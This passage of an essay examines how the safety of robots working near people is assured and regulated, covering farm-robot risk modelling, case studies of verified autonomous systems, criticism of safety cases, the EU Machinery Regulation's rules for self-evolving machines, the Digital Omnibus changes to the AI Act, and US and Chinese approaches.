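According to the University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)*, farmworkers make up 1% of the British workforce but suffer 20% of deaths at work. Their death rate is about 25 times that of other workers. Each year, 4% of farmworkers have a non-fatal accident. MeSAPro set out safety requirements for robots that support fruit pickers, and its final report offers guidelines for farms where robots and people share the workspace. The accident figures are a reason to use robots for dangerous jobs, but also to be careful about adding another heavy machine to an already dangerous workplace.

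*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance* (2025) examines a robot that drives through strawberry tunnels at night and shines ultraviolet light on the plants to control mildew. The light harms human eyes, so the researchers modelled the robot, its detection system and a person who might walk in, and calculated how much a better detector or a more elaborate warning system would reduce the risk.

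A much simpler calculation with invented figures shows why this is useful early in development. Suppose ten people a year enter a tunnel during treatment, the detector misses one person in 100, and half of the people heed the warning and leave. Somebody is then exposed about once in 20 years (10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year). If nine out of ten people heeded the warning, this would fall to once in 100 years. If instead the detector missed only one person in 1,000, it would fall to once in 200 years. The maker can compare those gains with the cost before building anything. But the multiplication assumes that the two protections fail independently, and both might fail if a picker is asleep under the plants.

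Some of the broadest recent material comes from Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop that 30 people attended in June 2024. It compares eleven case studies, of which the nuclear inspection robot with a separate stop monitor is one. Several others bear on robots that work near people:

- A team wrote 20 formal requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, and deliberately introduced faults. Monitors could detect the faults. Tests on a physical arm also showed that requirements which had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.
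- A robot that hands a table leg to a co-worker was supposed to do so only if the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure were right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements behind the others.
- Another team checked the decision rules of a domestic robot called Care-O-bot in a house full of sensors. Residents can program new behaviours for it, so the team also built support for verifying what residents enter.
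- For a drone that inspects mines, where there is no satellite positioning, engineers collected safety-case evidence that it could retrace its path and land after losing its signal. The worst outcome they considered was an explosion.

These projects show that engineers can produce good evidence for a narrow, well-described task. The table-leg project is the most encouraging, since comparing the results of different methods has a fair chance of exposing a mistake in one model. Farrell and colleagues list scaling that approach to less narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. For Care-O-bot, the open problems they list are changing homes and the variety of people in them.

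The comparison is also biased in a way that matters for household robots, because machine learning is "not central" in eight of the eleven systems. A model checker could check the rules Care-O-bot follows because engineers wrote them, but it can't check a vision-language-action model in the same way. The case studies are therefore good support for safety cases about feed pushers, but much weaker support for those about robots that take any spoken instruction. Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

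### Do safety cases mostly convince their authors?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that writing a safety case invites confirmation bias. If a company asks its engineers to argue that a robot is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

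In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but it had become paperwork to confirm the existing belief that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the work on the safety case.

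Defenders of safety cases usually reply that this was a bad one, and that writing a good one involves looking for what could go wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want safety case writers to search actively for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and to record them, including the ones they have answered. A reviewer can then see that someone considered the calf, and judge whether the answer was adequate. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and more readable and renaming them "risk cases". Checking compliance with a list of rules can also miss hazards, because an inspector has no particular reason to ask about one that isn't on the list, such as the calf.

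This reply is only partly convincing. Asking for defeaters changes the format of the safety case but not the company's incentive to sell the robot, and a company that chooses its own defeaters can choose easy ones. For example, it can write at length about the calf in the shadow and leave out whether the robot's bumper is too high for a toddler.

Some of the doubts about a safety case should come from people who gain nothing from the sale. Farmers and vets would be good at this because they know where animals lie down at night. A regulator could pay them to spend a day looking for flaws in the argument. Automated searches like the one by Hodge and colleagues also help, because a program has no financial stake in the launch date. But their search works from descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, so if the company's description of the barn doesn't mention calves, the search may not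 produce a scenario that includes them.

### How a machine gets approval in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the maker to assess the risks, design the machine to meet the law's essential safety requirements and compile technical documentation, though it doesn't call this a safety case. Once a conformity assessment has shown that the machine meets those requirements, the maker signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The maker must keep the documentation for at least ten years and give authorities the source code if they need it to check compliance.

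For most machines, the maker carries out this assessment alone. The law requires an outside check only for categories that it lists in an annex:

| Category | Who assesses conformity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the annex | The maker | An ordinary feed pusher |
| Part B of the annex | The maker, if it follows recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and otherwise an outside body | Portable chainsaws for wood, devices that detect people |
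| Part A of the annex | Always an outside body | Vehicle lifts, self-evolving safety components based on machine learning |

The outside body, called a notified body, examines a specimen of the product, the maker's quality system or each individual machine, depending on the procedure.

The annex doesn't list humanoids, so a maker could approve a 129 kg walking robot without an outside check, although a chainsaw may need one. If the humanoid has a built-in safety system that is self-evolving and uses machine learning, an outside body must assess the robot, but only "in respect of" that system, so it wouldn't have to examine whether the robot might fall on somebody. The European Commission can add categories to Part A if they present a serious inherent risk and, for example, no harmonised standards cover them or the methods for assessing their risks are uncertain. Balancing humanoids seem to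 meet these conditions.

Anyone who changes a machine after its sale may have to take it through approval again. This applies to physical or digital changes that the maker didn't plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require additional protection. A farm contractor who installed homemade software to double a feed pusher's speed could become its legal manufacturer. An update that the original maker had planned wouldn't count, however much it altered the robot's behaviour, but the maker must still keep the product compliant.

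### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and these data must be kept for one year.

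Limits on movement are fairly easy to enforce. A feed pusher can stop if it leaves its alley, and a tester can check that it does. Limits on the task are harder to enforce, because the rule restricts a generalist robot only as much as the maker's definition of its task does. The maker of a restaurant robot might define its task as "clearing tables", which would rule out mixing cleaning products. But the maker could also define it as "helping staff", and it is hard to think of any action that this definition would rule out.

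The duty to allow correction at all times doesn't specify who must make the correction or how fast. If a robot has learned to drive too close to cows, the maker could presumably comply by sending a new version the next day. In the meantime, the farmer would need to switch the robot off.

Recorded decisions would help investigators determine whether a robot missed a calf or detected it and carried on. However, the regulation provides for these data only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and it doesn't give an injured farmhand access to them. The data may also no longer exist if someone reports an injury after 14 months. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years.

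A bigger uncertainty is what "self-evolving" means, because the regulation doesn't define it. Read literally, the term covers systems that keep changing in use. Most robots that use learned models today probably don't change between updates, because the maker freezes the model after training and then installs it. If frozen models don't count, a camera system that decides whether a calf is in the way might not need the mandatory outside check, although it is just as hard to interpret as one that keeps learning. The term could also be read more loosely, to include any behaviour that comes from training. Makers and notified bodies need to know which reading is correct before they can tell which procedure applies. The broader reading seems safer, since the difficulty of checking a model comes mainly from how it was made.

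### Robots outside the Machinery Regulation

The law excludes motor vehicles, so a driverless taxi goes through vehicle approval instead. It also excludes ships, aircraft, tractors (though not machinery mounted on them), weapons, machines for military or police purposes, and research machines for temporary laboratory use.

The EU Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under European rules on low-voltage electrical products or radio equipment. A household robot with Wi-Fi would probably come under the radio rules, whose safety objectives are much shorter and weren't written for a machine that can pick up a pan of soup. The exclusion makes less sense for a robot that shares a room with a toddler all day than it did for toasters.

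The regulation also lets makers show non-compliant machines at trade fairs and demonstrations, as long as a sign makes this clear and "adequate measures" protect people.

### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery, but in July 2026 the European Union changed this by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

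The adopted text moves the Machinery Regulation from one list in the AI Act to another, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and ensure a "level of protection consistent with" the AI Act. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are dedicated standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

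The argument for the change is that machinery makers would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping laws. The maker of a feed pusher with a learned safety system would have had to assess its risks under both and reconcile their different rules on how long to keep records. A small manufacturer might have spent money on this that could have gone into night trials with dummy calves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, summarises the result as "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety". Members passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

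Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) see a gap in protection and attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, they imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that AI safeguards for machinery are now unsettled until 2028, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them, and that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category.

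The adopted text supports only part of this. The same law postpones the high-risk requirements for AI in every kind of product on the AI Act's lists to 2 August 2028, which is also the Commission's deadline for machinery. The forklift's maker would therefore have had until then to meet them even if machinery had not been moved to another list. Ståhl and Romani also go too far when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since its rules on recording decisions and on outside assessment apply from January 2027. But those rules may not help the forklift driver if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models.

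Their worry about what happens after the deadline is better founded. The AI Act's requirements would have started to apply automatically. The new ones depend on the Commission writing them in time, and the Parliament or the member states' governments can block them by objecting. If they were blocked in the summer of 2028, there would be a gap in the requirements.

The list of requirements to be carried over also leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including employers' duty to tell workers before introducing such a system at work. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses makers and sellers of machines, so warehouse staff might have to rely on national workplace law to learn that a model now controls when the forklift brakes.

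The complaint about duplication has some merit, but the AI Act already allowed makers to combine its paperwork with what other product laws require, as Ståhl and Romani point out and the Omnibus confirms. Having one law for one machine is still simpler, but whether it is as safe depends on a text that the Commission has yet to finish. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by publishing a draft well before 2028 and stating whether frozen models are covered. The answer affects both whether a product needs an outside assessment and whether its AI counts as high-risk, because AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment.

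### The United States and China

American law relies less on approval before sale. Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Some states, such as California, also require permits for driverless cars. The federal workplace regulator has no specific standard for robots and applies general duties to employers, often referring to industry standards. Household robots need no general federal approval before sale. Companies can therefore bring new machines to market quickly, but regulators often learn about a weakness from an accident or a recall.

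Some American companies write safety cases anyway. Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed one before its trucks began driving in Texas with no one on board. Companies have good commercial reasons to write them, because one serious crash can end a business, as happened to Cruise. But a company that writes a safety case voluntarily can decide who reviews it and how much of it the public may read.

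China is writing standards for humanoid robots, and its industry ministry plans to add mandatory ones. Mandatory numerical limits are easier for a small maker to follow, and for an inspector to enforce, than a requirement to argue convincingly that a robot is safe. But a single limit can be wrong for a particular robot, and a maker who has met it has little reason to check for other risks. Rules for humanoids may also not cover a household robot on wheels, even if it has the same arms, runs the same model and does the same tasks.
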